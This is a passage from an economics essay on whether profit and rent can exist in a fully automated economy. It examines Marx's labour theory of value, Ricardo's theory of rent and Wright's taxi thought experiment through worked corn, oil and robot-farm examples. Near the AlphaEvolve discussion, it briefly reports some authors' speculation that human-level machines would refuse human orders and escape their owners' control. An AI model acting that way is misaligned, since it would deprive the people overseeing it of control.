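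Real robots last longer than one period, so Vienneau (2010), in *Full Unemployment*, treats a robot that is a year older as one of the outputs of production. In his model, the automated factories belong to firms whose shares trade on a stock exchange. Shareholders sell shares in firms that earn little and buy shares in those that earn more, which tends to equalise the rate of profit. He also cites "The Robots", a model by the Cambridge economist Joan Robinson in which some standard parts, such as nuts and bolts, go into both the robots and the goods for sale.

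### Whether it would still be capitalism

Heteconomist, which follows the temporal reading of Marx that Kliman and Freeman defend, accepts that a purely mechanical economy could produce a surplus of goods, but holds that this surplus would have no value in Marx's sense. Without wage labour, such an economy would not be capitalist, even if some authority still made people work for their living. Levy (2007), in *fully automated economy and capitalism*, reaches the same conclusion in an exchange with Cockshott, since without workers there is no surplus value. When Cockshott asks who would consume the output, Levy answers "parasites who live off of the product produced by the robots".

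The owners, Levy's parasites, would still have plenty to live on. Cockshott agreed in the exchange that without wage labour nobody could speak of capitalism "in the normal sense", but he added that firms might still aim for the highest profit and that prices would not have to be zero. Their dispute is mostly over words. If "profit" means income from the unpaid work of employees, then a workerless economy has no profit by definition, but we cannot infer from that definition what the owner of a robot factory would earn.

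The objection is stronger against reading Steedman's example as a picture of present-day capitalism. Marx was trying to explain how employers gain from people who must sell their labour power to live. Steedman's owners do not depend on anyone else's work, and anyone who owns no machines is outside the economy. The example therefore has no bearing on whether today's employers gain at their workers' expense.

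### Value without producers

Bhandari (2006), writing on the same email list, argues that the law of value applies only to a society that has to divide its labour time among different tasks and does so by buying and selling. A fully automated economy has no labour time to divide, so labour could not regulate its prices. On this view, Steedman and Pack solve a different problem, which is how a surplus of useful goods is distributed.

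Bhandari therefore also gives up the prediction of zero profit, because if labour content does not regulate prices in a workerless economy, zero labour content does not imply that the owners earn nothing. The owners would still have to divide software and hardware among industries, and separate owners would still need prices to trade. Prices might disappear if each owner had a complete set of robots and traded with nobody. Such an owner would have no sales and no money profit, but would still have more goods each year than the robots used up.

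Another contributor, whom Bhandari quotes, objects to any use of imaginary economies. He draws a comparison with his theory of horses, which implies that they do not talk. A talking horse is logically possible, but that does not refute the theory. Similarly, he argues, there is a historical reason why profit without surplus labour never occurs. He is the only one of these respondents who denies that the owners' income could ever exist, and he may be right if full automation never arrives.

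But the comparison is a weaker defence of Marx than it seems. Imagining a talking horse does not refute the theory that horses do not talk, because that theory only describes the horses that exist. Marx made a stronger claim, that machines cannot yield profit because they pass on only their own value. In Steedman's economy, machines produce more than is needed to replace them, and the owners' income follows from that surplus and from ownership. The case with a tenth of the labour is also harder to dismiss as fantasy. It still includes surplus labour, but far less than before, and the rate of profit is more than twice as high.

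Charasoff argued in 1910 that the rate of profit is positive if and only if surplus labour is positive, a result later called the Fundamental Marxian Theorem. His version assumes that every industry employs labour directly, so it does not settle in Marx's favour the question of whether profit requires human labour. Mori treats Dmitriev's workerless case as a counterexample to the theorem, but it would be more exact to say that the case falls outside the conditions under which Charasoff's argument works.

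### Prices that change during the year

The remaining reply objects to the method of calculation, in which Steedman and Pack use the same price for a good whether a firm buys or sells it. Bhandari (2002) notes that Shaikh, the American economist Fred Moseley and the temporal school all reject this procedure, and that under each of their approaches a fully automated economy would have no profit. A reader of Vienneau's post raised Kliman's version of the objection, that Marx was describing an economy of constant technical change, in which output prices differ from input prices.

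Whether a corn farm run entirely by robots makes a profit depends on how the corn is valued. Suppose the robots never wear out, and each year the owner plants 100 units of corn, harvests 200, eats 100 and replants the rest. The first year's seed costs €1 a unit. On the temporal account, the seed passes its €100 of value on to the harvest and no labour adds any more, so the 200 units are worth €100, or €0.50 each, and profit is zero. The next year's seed costs €50, the harvest is worth €50, and profit is zero again. If the price instead stays at €1, the owner makes €100 a year on a capital of €100.

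On both accounts, the owner eats 100 units of corn every year and never runs out of seed. Zero profit in money and a halving of prices amount to a 100 per cent return in corn, because €100 buys twice as much corn at the end of the year as at the beginning. On the temporal account, the owner therefore makes no profit in money but still has an income.

Steedman's procedure does not assume its conclusion either, since the same equations can give a rate of profit of zero or less. The rate is zero when the software industry needs four units of hardware, and negative when it needs more. Kurz and Salvadori give the usual reason for solving for prices and the rate of profit together. Capital is a collection of goods, so calculating the rate of profit requires their prices, but calculating those prices requires the rate of profit.

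Shaikh's repeated calculation presumably fails because it starts from labour contents, which are all zero in a workerless economy, so every round gives zero again. Any positive starting prices would have led to the answer, as Charasoff found. Moseley reaches zero because he derives total profit from surplus labour before he considers individual prices, so without labour there is no profit to distribute.

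Falling prices could stop production even though the robots could feed everyone who owned them. If the price of corn halved every year, an owner who locked €100 in a drawer could buy twice as much corn a year later, and would have no reason to plant any. But the halving comes from the premise that only living labour adds value, not from anything about the robots or the corn, and Dmitriev's example was meant to test that premise.

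## Is human labour different from every other input?

Calculations that give zero profit in a workerless economy assume that only living labour adds value. Marx's defenders have tried to support this assumption without relying on his own accounts, some with a theorem that links profit to surplus labour and others by appealing to abilities that people have and machines lack.

### Profit and surplus labour

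Okishio proved in 1963 that the rate of profit is positive exactly when workers perform surplus labour. Michio Morishima later named this result the Fundamental Marxian Theorem, and many Marxists took it as proof that labour is the only source of profit. Charasoff's 1910 result was an early version of the theorem.

In the simplest version, which Yoshihara (2014) describes in *A Progressive Report on Marxian Economic Theory*, each industry makes one good by one method and employs labour directly. The economy can produce a surplus of every good, and competition gives all industries the same rate of profit. Workers own no means of production, all do the same kind of work, and spend their whole wage on a fixed bundle of goods. Let b be the goods that an hour's wage, w, buys. With p, A, ℓ, v and r as before, and wages paid in advance, prices satisfy

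p = (1 + r)(pA + wℓ), where w = pb

and the theorem is that

r > 0 if and only if vb < 1.

Here vb is the labour needed to produce what an hour's wage buys, so owners make a profit exactly when vb is less than one hour.

In the corn economy, a unit of corn takes half a unit of seed and an hour of work, and its labour content is two hours. If the hourly wage is b units of corn, growing a unit costs 0.5 + b units, so the farm makes a profit when b is below 0.5. An hour's wage contains 2b hours of labour, which is less than one hour when b is below 0.5. If b is 0.3, the wage contains 0.6 hours of labour and the rate of profit is 25 per cent.

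The theorem's most important assumption for automation is that no industry can produce anything without labour. Later versions allow several methods of production and processes that make more than one good, but they keep this assumption. Yoshihara and Veneziani (2011), in *Exploitation of Labour and Exploitation of Commodities*, impose it on every possible method. The theorem therefore cannot show that profit requires labour, because it assumes that production requires labour. In Steedman's workerless economy, the labour content of any wage would be zero, so vb would be less than 1 even though nobody performs surplus labour.

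### The exploitation of oil

The theorem has a second weakness, which affects economies with workers too. The American economists Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles, in *Structure and Practice in the Labor Theory of Value* (1981), and John Roemer a year later, arrived at what economists now call the generalised commodity exploitation theorem. It extends the same equivalence to any good that the production of all other goods requires, directly or indirectly. Profit is positive exactly when producing one unit of that good takes less than one unit of it.

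Renaud and Cockshott use oil as an example. The oil content of a television is the oil used to make its plastic, to power the manufacture of its parts and to transport it. A barrel of oil also has an oil content, which in a working economy is less than one barrel, perhaps a third.

Suppose that a barrel of oil takes 0.2 barrels of oil and an hour of work to produce, that a unit of corn takes the same inputs, and that workers spend their wages on corn. The two goods cost the same to make, so they have the same price, and each has a labour content of 1.25 hours. If the hourly wage is 0.4 units of corn, an hour's wage contains half an hour of labour. The oil account must include the oil behind the corn that workers eat. A unit of corn takes 0.2 barrels directly, plus the oil used to grow the 0.4 units that its grower eats, so its oil content x satisfies

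x = 0.2 + 0.4x

and x is a third of a barrel. A barrel of oil needs 0.2 barrels and the same 0.4 units of corn, so it also takes a third of a barrel. Higher wages give the following results:

| Hourly wage (units of corn) | Labour content of an hour's wage | Oil content of a barrel | Rate of profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 hours | 0.33 barrels | 66.7% |
| 0.6 | 0.75 hours | 0.5 barrels | 25% |
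| 0.8 | 1 hour | 1 barrel | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1.125 hours | 2 barrels | −9.1% |

At a wage of 0.4, the surplus is half an hour for every hour of work and two-thirds of a barrel for every barrel of oil. In Marx's terms, the rate of exploitation is 100 per cent for labour and 200 per cent for oil. Both surpluses fall to zero at the same wage as profit does.

Yoshihara explains that both theorems show only that the economy can produce a surplus after feeding its workers. One theorem measures this in labour and the other in another good. Fujimoto and Fujita (2008), in *A Refutation of the Commodity Exploitation Theorem*, also conclude that the oil version has nothing to do with exploitation. They add that an economy able to produce a surplus may still not make a profit, because profit also depends on prices. In 2009 Matsuo tried to refute the oil version by pointing to an asymmetry between labour and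 other goods, but *Exploitation and productiveness* presents a more general theorem in response and describes features of his argument as dubious.

Gintis and Bowles defended the labour theory by arguing that labour and labour power are not ordinary commodities. An employer who buys a barrel of oil knows how much heat it will give, but an employer who hires a worker for a day does not know how much work will come of it. Renaud and Cockshott mention water-powered mills, where work became more intense when the river was high. This difference between labour and other inputs helps explain why employers and workers fight over the pace of work, and why surplus labour can grow without any change in wages. But even with a fixed yield, a barrel of oil can give more heat than it took to produce.

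### Sharing labour and income

Yoshihara and Veneziani reply that the commodity theorem depends on a poor definition of exploitation, which describes technology and leaves out relations between people. They build instead on Duménil and Foley's approach, which compares the year's net output with the labour performed that year. On this definition, a worker is exploited if their share of all labour is greater than their share of national income. Employed workers without property are then exploited exactly when profits are positive.

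The equivalence fails for other goods. Suppose profits are zero and one owner supplies steel to production. The owner gets the steel replaced but receives no income, so their share of the steel supplied is greater than their share of income. The definition would count this owner as "steel-exploited", although nobody makes a profit. Labour differs because wages absorb the whole net income when profits are zero.

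This result depends on who receives which kind of income. Workers receive wages and owners of steel receive profits, so when profits fall to zero, only the owners lose their income. The result does not show that labour produced the income.

A further difficulty is how economists came to prefer this definition. Chinnock, Veneziani and Yoshihara (2024), in *Axiomatic Marxian Exploitation Theory*, describe decades in which economists changed the definition of exploitation whenever someone found an economy where profit and exploitation did not occur together. In one such economy, an hour of work yields two units of wool and one of mutton after the inputs are replaced. The worker's wage buys one unit of each, and the owner keeps a unit of wool and earns a rate of profit of 50 per cent. Producing the worker's bundle would still take a full hour, because an hour yields only one unit of mutton. If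 labour content means the least labour that could produce a bundle, as Morishima proposed in 1974, the worker receives as much labour as they give, and there is profit without exploitation. If wool and mutton have the same price, however, the worker does all the work for two-thirds of the income, so they are exploited according to the definition based on shares.

Chinnock and colleagues report that economists have since made the link between profit and exploitation an axiom that any acceptable definition of exploitation must satisfy. Of the three main definitions they compare, only the one based on shares satisfies it in every economy they consider. This is a reasonable way to work out what Marxists mean by exploitation, but it is not evidence that profit comes from labour, because the definition was chosen to make profit and exploitation coincide.

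Girardi, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Exploitation*, derive the same definition from different axioms that do not involve profit. The most important is that nobody can be exploited unless somebody else is an exploiter. The other two concern how the labour a person receives changes with their assets and with the goods they choose. Their measure captures both long hours and low income. By this measure, just over three-quarters of Americans were exploited between 1975 and 2022.

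The definition gives odd results near full automation. If robots did everything except one hour of maintenance a week, the person who did that hour would supply all of the economy's labour and would count as exploited even if they received 90 per cent of national income. If robots took over the maintenance too, total labour would be zero and nobody would have a share of it to compare with their income.

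Roemer concluded that the injustice lies in the unequal ownership of productive assets, not the unequal exchange of labour. His approach still applies in a workerless economy, where people who own robots have an income and everyone else has none, but it gives labour no special role.

### A taxi driver in a box

In *Why Machines Don't Create Value*, Wright (2021) defends Marx but accepts that one could calculate a surplus of oil or corn as well as of labour. He therefore looks for a difference between people and machines in production itself, starting with a thought experiment modelled on Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence.

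A taxi company earns a profit from a driver who works inside a closed box. Passengers can talk to the driver and pay by card, but they cannot see inside. The company then replaces the driver with a robot that drives in exactly the same way and costs as much to make and maintain as the driver earned. Passengers notice nothing, and the company's profit does not change. Machine labour seems to yield as much surplus as human labour did.

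Wright considers nine replies that Marxists might make and rejects them all:

| Reply | Wright's answer |
|---|---|
| Value is a relation between people | This repeats Marx's theory, which the experiment puts in question |
| Every society must divide its labour among tasks | Capitalism also divides up land and machines |
| Every production process uses human labour | Every process uses other inputs as well |
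| Only people maintain and reproduce themselves | Animals do too, and a robot could order its own spare parts |
| Only people plan their work | Animals and robots follow goals of a kind, and only behaviour matters for profit |
| Only workers struggle for a larger share | Capitalists do too, often with more success, but that does not make them the source of profit |
| Only workers can refuse to work | Machines break down, and profit stops then too |
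| People control production | In some factories machines direct the workers, and competition drives everyone |
| People made the machines | People have never worked without tools or help from nature |

He is right that each of these points is partly true but does not answer the experiment. Marx's theory explains the result for a single company, since a firm without workers can receive surplus value produced elsewhere. Wright accepts this, but the explanation does not apply if robots replace every worker.

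Suppose that corn-fuelled robots replace all the workers in the oil and corn economy, and that an hour of robot work takes 0.4 units of corn, the same as an hour's wage did. Every cost is the same as before, so prices do not change and the rate of profit stays at 66.7 per cent. A barrel of oil still takes a third of a barrel to produce. The only change in the accounts is that the labour content of everything is now zero.

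In *Comment on "Why Machines Don't Create Value"* (2021), a letter to Cosmonaut, the magazine that published Wright's article, Gil Schaeffer blames such results on Marx keeping "two sets of accounting books". If Marx treated workers as he treats machines, a worker whose lifetime upkeep took 500 days of labour would add 500 days to the product and create no surplus.

Ross (2023) argues in *The Relevance of Marx's Value Theory in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that competition justifies treating human labour differently from other inputs. If a robot produced goods worth more than its cost, investors would build more of these robots until the price of the goods fell to that cost. He also imagines a robot that works ten hours a day, spending four on its own upkeep and reproduction and six making widgets. The owner would have a surplus of widgets, but competition would drive their price to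 zero.

This leaves out what else the robot could do in those six hours. If widgets sold for nothing, owners would use their robots to build more robots or make something else, and widgets would become scarce. Their price would rise until owners could earn as much from widgets as from the alternatives, just as the price of gold does in Pack's example. Widgets would be free only if the owners already had as many as anyone wanted.

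### Working harder and smarter

Wright's own answer is that the experiment leaves out time. Suppose Uber switches to robot drivers, Lyft keeps its human ones, and demand for restaurant deliveries then grows. Lyft's profit rises because its drivers notice the demand and start carrying food between passengers. Uber's profit doesn't rise because its robots cannot notice the change.

Wright generalises this into the causal powers thesis: "Humans have universal causal powers. Machines have particular causal powers." In any kind of production, people can work longer or more intensely, which produces what Marx called absolute surplus value. They can also find better methods, which make workers' consumption goods cheaper and produce relative surplus value. A person chosen at random might do either, but a brick or a chair never will. He concludes that only labour can change the level of profit, and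 that Marx's theory is about these changes rather than the level itself.

Critics from different sides agree that Wright's view is not Marx's theory. Schaeffer points out that Marx assumed that capitalists, not workers, introduce new technology. Ross adds that Marx traced profit to wage labour, not to human creativity. Einstein, for example, worked out special relativity in his spare time while employed at a patent office. On Wright's view, relativity was an enormous source of profit, but on Marx's, only Einstein's work for the patent office could be one.

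A theory of changes in profit also does not explain why profit exists. If methods, wages, hours and the intensity of work stay the same, the oil and corn economy still earns 66.7 per cent every year. Marx's spinner, who works twelve hours a day and is paid for six, likewise produces three shillings of surplus value every day. Marx set out to explain where this surplus value comes from when nothing changes.

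Wright could answer that today's profit results from past improvements, all of which people made. That may well be true historically. But if people are the source of the profit machines now yield because they once worked on those machines, his answer is close to the reply that people made the machines, a reply he rejects. He also allows that machines can maintain an existing level of profit for a time, and gives no reason why they could not do so for as long as conditions stay the same.

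Profit can change without people working harder or smarter. In the oil and corn economy, a fall in the wage from 0.6 to 0.4 units of corn raises the rate of profit from 25 to 66.7 per cent, with no change in work or methods. A good harvest or a new oilfield can raise profits too. An owner can also run a machine faster or through the night, much as a restaurant owner can make the cooks work faster.

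### Labour as the universal input

Renaud and Cockshott also think that human versatility matters, but they use it to explain prices rather than profit. Steam engines replaced horses quickly because horses could only pull, whereas people can learn almost any task. Renaud and Cockshott attribute this versatility to a combination of hands, language and the ability to understand what others are thinking, which no other species has. They acknowledge that one could build a consistent theory of value on oil or steel, but prefer labour because it predicts prices better.

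Their account avoids Wright's objection that every process uses other inputs too. They claim only that labour's presence in every process helps to explain why labour time regulates prices, not that it makes labour the source of profit. Wright's thesis would also fail if machines became as versatile as people, but he draws a stronger conclusion from human versatility than they do.

Renaud and Cockshott think universal robots would end labour's special role, but in 2016, when they were writing, such robots seemed far off. A clothes-folding robot at their university weighed a ton and needed a reinforced floor.

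If robots did become universal, one could measure goods in robot-hours instead of labour hours. Cockshott (2005), in *Why aren't non-labourers sources of value?*, accepts that whether robots produce value is partly a matter of definition. He asks that any rival theory give each good a definite number and predict prices better than the labour theory does. Robot-hours easily meet the first condition. In the oil and corn economy run by robots, each good contains 1.25 robot-hours, just as it contained 1.25 labour hours before. Showing that they meet the second would take price data from an economy that uses such robots.

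### Machines that improve methods

Wright allows that the difference between people and machines may be temporary. He regards humans as machines that evolution built, and sees no reason in principle why people could not build others with the same abilities. He expects an intermediate stage of "hybrid capital", machines that can produce new surplus value for a while before they become obsolete. Two years later Ross asked whether, on this view, ChatGPT was already a source of value.

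For some AI systems the answer would be a partial yes. In 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a system that writes computer programs, tests them and develops the best ones further. It found a better way to assign jobs to the machines in Google's data centres, which freed an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing capacity. It also made one step in training Google's Gemini models 23 per cent faster, which cut their overall training time by 1 per cent. This is working smarter in Wright's sense, since Google got more out of the same machines.

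AlphaEvolve works only on problems where a program can score each attempt automatically, so it could not have noticed a new demand for restaurant deliveries. Its results contradict the claim that only people can improve methods of production, but not the weaker claim that people are the only input that can do so in every kind of work.

Wright (2021) anticipated such cases in a reply to his critics, *Ian Wright Responds on Machines and Value*. He argued that more adaptable robots only change the starting point, because people would still upgrade, reprogram or replace them. People did choose the problems that AlphaEvolve worked on. But if every improvement is credited to whoever set up the machine, no invention by a machine could count against the thesis.

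Wright expects that machines with all our abilities would probably refuse to take orders from us. Renaud and Cockshott similarly suggest that such robots would share human motives. If they are right, the owners of these machines might lose their profits, but only because they had lost control of the machines, not because the machines produced no surplus. However, the ability to invent may not bring such motives with it, since AlphaEvolve found better methods for Google without any pay.

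## Rent from land

The workerless economies described so far had robots that could copy everything their owners needed, which is impossible with land. If good fields are scarce, landowners can charge for their use, whether people or robots do the farming. In Ricardo's theory, they can charge a differential rent equal to the extra income that better land yields over the worst land in use.

### Why the worst land matters

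Ricardo defined rent as payment for the "original and indestructible powers of the soil". A tenant pays more for a farm with barns, drains and fences, but Ricardo counted the extra as a return on the capital invested in these improvements.

Ricardo imagined three grades of land that yield 100, 90 and 80 quarters of corn (a quarter is an old measure of grain) from the same capital and labour, after the labourers have been fed. While the best land is plentiful, nobody pays rent for it. Once a growing population needs the second grade too, the owner of the best land can charge 10 quarters, because a farmer does equally well with 90 quarters and no rent or 100 quarters and a rent of 10. When the third grade comes into use, rent on the best land rises to 20 quarters and the owner of the second grade can charge 10.

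The price of corn has to cover costs and the usual profit on the worst land in use, or farmers would abandon that land and there would be too little corn. Corn from better land costs less to grow but sells at the same price, and the landowners collect the difference as rent. Ricardo concluded that "a rent is paid because corn is high", not the other way round. If all the landlords gave up their rents, the price would not fall, because the worst land pays no rent. The tenants would keep the money.

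### The same fields without workers

Suppose robots grow corn, which is also their fuel and the material for their spare parts. They use up 100 units of corn a year on each of three fields. Field A yields 150 units a year, B yields 130 and C yields 120.

If A and B are in use, robots on B earn 30 per cent. The owner of A can charge a rent of 20 units, which leaves the robot owner with 130, the same as on B. At a rent of 25 the robot owners would prefer B, and at 15 they would outbid each other for A. If C is needed too, the rate of profit is 20 per cent on all three, and the rent is 30 on A and 10 on B.

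| Fields in use | Rate of profit | Profit | Rent on A | Rent on B | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50 | 0 | – | 50 |
| A and B | 30% | 60 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| A, B and a first corner of C | 20% | 40 | 30 | 10 | 80 |
| A, B and all of C | 20% | 60 | 30 | 10 | 100 |

The second and third rows show the effect of scarcity. A and B yield the same surplus of 80 in both, but once people need even a little corn from C, rent doubles from 20 to 40 and profit falls from 60 to 40. Nobody has worked, and the landowners have done nothing different. A person who owned both field A and its robots would still get 50 units a year, of which 30 would now be rent.

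Corn also becomes more expensive. Suppose other robots turn 100 units of corn into 100 units of cloth, without using land. Cloth makers must earn the common rate of profit, so their cloth sells for 130 units of corn when the rate is 30 per cent and for 120 when it is 20 per cent. The price of a unit of corn therefore rises from 0.77 to 0.83 units of cloth. Ricardo explained such a rise by the extra labour that poor land requires. Here the price rises because the robots use up more corn for each unit they grow.

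Ricardo had already done a similar calculation entirely in wheat in *An Essay on Profits* (1815). A capital of 200 quarters, made up of equipment and wages, yields a profit of 100, or 50 per cent. Land of the same quality but further away needs a capital of 210 quarters, because the crop has to be carried further, and yields a profit of 90. The rate of profit falls to 43 per cent on both, and the nearer land pays a rent of 14 quarters. As farming extends over eight grades of land, total profit rises to 275 quarters and then falls to 205½, while rent climbs to 314½. Replacing the workers with robots that used up the same amount of wheat would leave every figure unchanged, because wages enter the calculation only as an amount of wheat.

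Better technology can reverse the shift towards rent. If improved robots raised the yield of each field by 25 units, A and B could supply more than all three fields did before, so C would go out of use. The rate of profit would jump to 55 per cent and the rent on A would fall to 20. But if only A improved, from 150 to 160, C would still be needed and the whole gain would go to the owner of A. Murray, in *Value and Theory of Rent*, points out that Marx criticised Ricardo for treating one possibility as the general rule. In the first half of the eighteenth century, English rents had risen while grain prices fell. Landowners would not necessarily end up taking everything in an automated economy, because the outcome would depend on whether demand for what land produces grew faster than yields.

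### Marx's waterfall

Marx accepted the differential principle and illustrated it in *Capital Vol. III Part VI* with factories instead of farms. In his example, most factories run on steam. Their goods cost £100 to make and sell for £115, a profit of 15 per cent. A few factories run on waterfalls and make the same goods for £90. They also sell them for £115, so their profit is £25.

A manufacturer with a better machine would also earn extra profit, but only until competitors copied the machine. Competitors can't copy a waterfall, so its owner can charge £10 a year, which brings the manufacturer's costs up to £100 and leaves him with the same £15 profit as everyone else. Basu (2018), in *A Marxist Theory of Rent*, calculates rent as the capital invested multiplied by the difference between the rate of profit on that site and the average rate. For the waterfall this gives £90 × (27.8% − 15%),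 or £11.50. This is higher than Marx's £10 because Marx treats the rent as part of the capital on which the manufacturer must earn 15%.

Marx thought the £10 of extra profit comes from labour, which produces more with the help of falling water. He called the waterfall itself only the "natural basis" of the extra profit. Ownership is not the source either, he argued, since a manufacturer who used an unclaimed waterfall would earn the same extra profit and keep it. He added that a useful thing that people could obtain without labour would have no exchange value.

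The first conclusion holds in a workerless economy, but the second does not. The £10 is a difference between two costs, so it would be the same if robots ran every factory, as long as the steam factories were still needed and their costs and prices did not change. Ricardo had a better explanation of why some useful things are free. Air and the pressure of steam cost nothing because they are inexhaustible and open to everyone. He argued that if they came in limited amounts and different qualities, and people could own them, they would earn rent as land does. Corn from field A takes no labour, but it has a price because it is scarce.

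### Rent on the worst land

In Ricardo's theory the worst land in use pays no rent. Marx doubted that any landowner would let it for nothing. In *Capital Vol. III Part VI* he argued that owners can keep land out of use until the price of corn rises enough to pay them something, which he called absolute rent. This rent helps to cause the high price of corn, whereas Ricardo held that the high price causes rent. In *Theories of Surplus Value*, Marx objected that Ricardo reasoned as if capital could move freely onto any land, when in most capitalist countries the land is already owned.

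Absolute rent can also exist without workers. Suppose the owner of C refuses to let robots use the land for less than 4 units of rent. This leaves 116 of the 120 units produced on C, and the rate of profit falls to 16 per cent everywhere. Rents are now 34 on A, 14 on B and 4 on C, so the landowners receive 52 of the surplus of 100. The price of a unit of corn rises from 0.83 to 0.86 units of cloth.

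Marx used his theory of value to set an upper limit on absolute rent. He supposed that farming used more labour for each pound of capital than industry did. If workers produce surplus value equal to their wages, industrial goods made with 85 of constant capital and 15 of wages have a value of 115, and farm goods made with 75 of constant capital and 25 of wages have a value of 125. If capital could move freely, both would sell for 120. But landowners obstruct its movement into farming, so farm goods can sell for up to 125. Subtracting the 100 of capital and a normal profit of 15 leaves up to 10 for rent.

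Marx accepted that this rent would disappear if farming became as mechanised as industry. Under full automation no industry pays wages, so his limit on this rent is zero. Yet the owner of C could still refuse to let anyone in, and the 4 units come from that power to refuse.

Refusing might not succeed, however. Basu gave absolute rent an important place in his 2018 model, but in *A Reformulated Version of Marx's Theory of Ground Rent*, Basu (2022) concluded that it is zero when farmers choose how much capital to invest on each plot to maximise their profit. In that case, neither labour-intensive farming nor the monopoly power of landlords can create it. A similar limit applies to the owner of C. If another 100 units of input on A would add 117 to the harvest, robot owners would rather invest there than accept 16 per cent on C, so the owner of C could charge no more than 3. Marx had noticed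 part of this. He wrote that if all the suitable land were already leased, landowners could no longer keep capital out, and all rent would be differential.

### Is rent a share of surplus value?

In *Capital Vol. III Part VII*, Marx claims that profit and rent are both shares of surplus value and together cannot exceed it. His limit on absolute rent is one case of this claim.

In the economy of three fields, profit and rent add up to 100 units of corn, although nobody works and surplus value is zero. If profit and rent came only from surplus value, they would also be zero. The rent cannot have come from workers in another industry, because there are none. Input, output and rent are all amounts of corn, so the result does not depend on how prices are set.

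Marx was right about the part of his claim that he shared with Ricardo, who wrote in 1815 that rent is "never a new creation of revenue". When C comes into use, A's owner gains exactly what the robot owners on A lose. *Elements for a Coherent Theory of Rent* (Flamant, 2021) makes the same point about leases. Renting out a field does not make it grow more wheat, so the landlord's income is the farmer's loss. Rent therefore redistributes a surplus, but the surplus need not consist of anyone's labour.

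The test is less decisive for a robot farm in an economy that employs people. If workers make the cloth, one could describe A's rent as their surplus labour, which reaches the landowner through the price of corn. Murray, who defends Marx, traces differential rent to the labour of farm workers, so he would have to look for another source on a farm without any. The three-field example doesn't rule out attributing the rent to the cloth workers, but it doesn't support doing so either, because the rent would be 30 with or without them. Whether such a description explains anything or only assumes its conclusion is a separate dispute.

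### Labour content when land is scarce

Sraffa included land in his price equations by giving each grade of land its own equation, with a term for rent. For the three fields the equations are

150 = 100(1 + r) + a

130 = 100(1 + r) + b

120 = 100(1 + r) + c

where r is the rate of profit and a, b and c are the rents. There are four unknowns and only three equations. The missing condition is that the worst land in use pays nothing.

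Flamant thinks that this makes Sraffa's theory circular, because economists need the prices to find out which land pays no rent, but need to know which land pays no rent to calculate the prices. This is a real difficulty, but they can solve it by trying each field in turn. If A pays no rent, the rate of profit is 50 per cent and B's rent is −20, so nobody would farm B. If B pays no rent, C's rent is −10. Every field has a rent of zero or more only if C pays no rent. Prices and the rate of profit also have to be solved together, and economists do not usually count that as a fault.

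The same difficulty matters more for labour values. Basu credits Heinz Kurz's 1978 work with the insight that the ranking of plots can change when wages or profits change. Suppose people grow corn on two kinds of land, and neither kind alone can supply enough. On the upland, a unit of corn takes 0.5 units of seed and one hour of work. In the valley, it takes 0.2 units of seed and two hours. Employers pay wages in corn, in advance.

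| Hourly wage (units of corn) | Cost per unit, upland | Cost per unit, valley | Land that pays no rent | Rate of profit | Labour content of corn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.70 | Upland | 33.3% | 2 hours |
| 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.90 | Valley | 11.1% | 2.5 hours |

Labour content here means the work it takes to produce one more unit, and farmers grow that unit on the land that still has room, which is the costlier kind. When the wage rises, the valley becomes the costlier kind, and the labour content of corn rises from 2 hours to 2.5, even though the methods available on each kind of land have not changed. Steedman argued that economists can calculate prices without labour values. When land is scarce, they also cannot calculate labour values until they know the wage and have compared costs.

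Otherwise, modern versions of the labour theory work fairly well for land. The Fundamental Marxian Theorem still gives the right answer if one measures the labour content of corn on land that earns no rent. An hour's wage contains half an hour of labour in the first row and 0.875 hours in the second, and both rates of profit are positive.

Rent is harder to explain by surplus labour. Suppose the wage rises to 0.4 units of corn an hour. Valley farms then only break even, so the rate of profit is zero, while upland farms can pay a rent of 0.1 units per unit produced. If each kind of land produces 100 units, the farms use 70 units as seed, the workers receive 120 units for 300 hours of work, and the landowners receive 10. At 2.5 hours of labour per unit, an hour's wage contains exactly an hour of labour, so there is no surplus labour, but the landowners still have an income.

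One could instead divide the 300 hours by the 130 units of net output, which gives 2.3 hours per unit. The rent then represents 23 hours of unpaid work, as Marx's claim requires. But a unit takes more labour than that on the worst plot, which sets the price. In Murray's account of Marx, labour on the worst plot determines how farm labour compares with labour elsewhere, and the extra value on better plots is surplus value that the workers there produce, so the 300 hours of work count as 325. This keeps rent within total surplus value, but only by attributing to the workers the extra value that comes from better land.

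Land can earn rent even when it is all of the same quality. *Land* (Woods 1990) distinguishes extensive rent, which depends on differences between grades of land, from intensive rent on uniform land. Suppose every robot field is like A, and a second 100 units of input on the same field add 125 to the harvest. Once all the fields are in use and some robot owners have doubled their input, the rate of profit is 25 per cent and the rent on every field is 25.

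Economists disagree about whether intensive rent enters into the price. Ricardo thought it did not, because the last portion of capital on a field pays no rent and that portion sets the price. Saverio Fratini argues that it does, so that even in the most favourable case goods do not exchange in proportion to the labour they embody. Suppose that corn is grown without seed or profit, and that an acre yields 10 units for 10 hours of work or 13 units for 15 hours. The three extra units take five extra hours, so corn sells for 1.67 hours' wages per unit. Yet a unit takes on average only 1 hour by the first method or 1.15 hours by the second. The price matches labour time if one counts only the last five hours, not all the work.

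### Marx's theory of rent without his theory of value

Marxists have argued for over a century about how much of Marx's theory of rent depends on his theory of value. Murray thinks that all of it does. In his view, Marx wanted to explain how owning a piece of nature, which cannot produce value, can bring in an income that looks independent of labour. Murray thinks absolute rent follows directly from the difference between values and prices of production.

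Bortkiewicz and, later, the economist Arghiri Emmanuel attacked this link. They saw no reason why landowners who can keep capital out of farming should be able to raise the price of corn only as far as its value. Emmanuel preferred to attribute absolute rent to ordinary monopoly power. He also thought Marx was inconsistent, because goods sell at their values only if capital competes, and here capital supposedly cannot enter farming.

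Murray replies that competition within farming is enough to keep corn from selling above its value. He argues that goods sold at their values before capital could move easily between industries, and that landowners kept farming in that earlier state. Corn could sell for more only if landowners colluded, and Marx assumed that they did not. This reply depends on the claim that farm goods once sold at their values, and Murray relies on Marx's statements for this. Even if the claim was true of early capitalism, it could not limit rents where corn has no labour content.

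The economist Samir Amin made the more practical objection that twentieth-century farming may use as much capital per worker as industry. Murray answers that when this happens, output depends more on capital and less on land, so every kind of rent gradually disappears. This does not follow, because farms run by robots may need just as much land, and the owners of fields A and B receive rent even though nobody works there.

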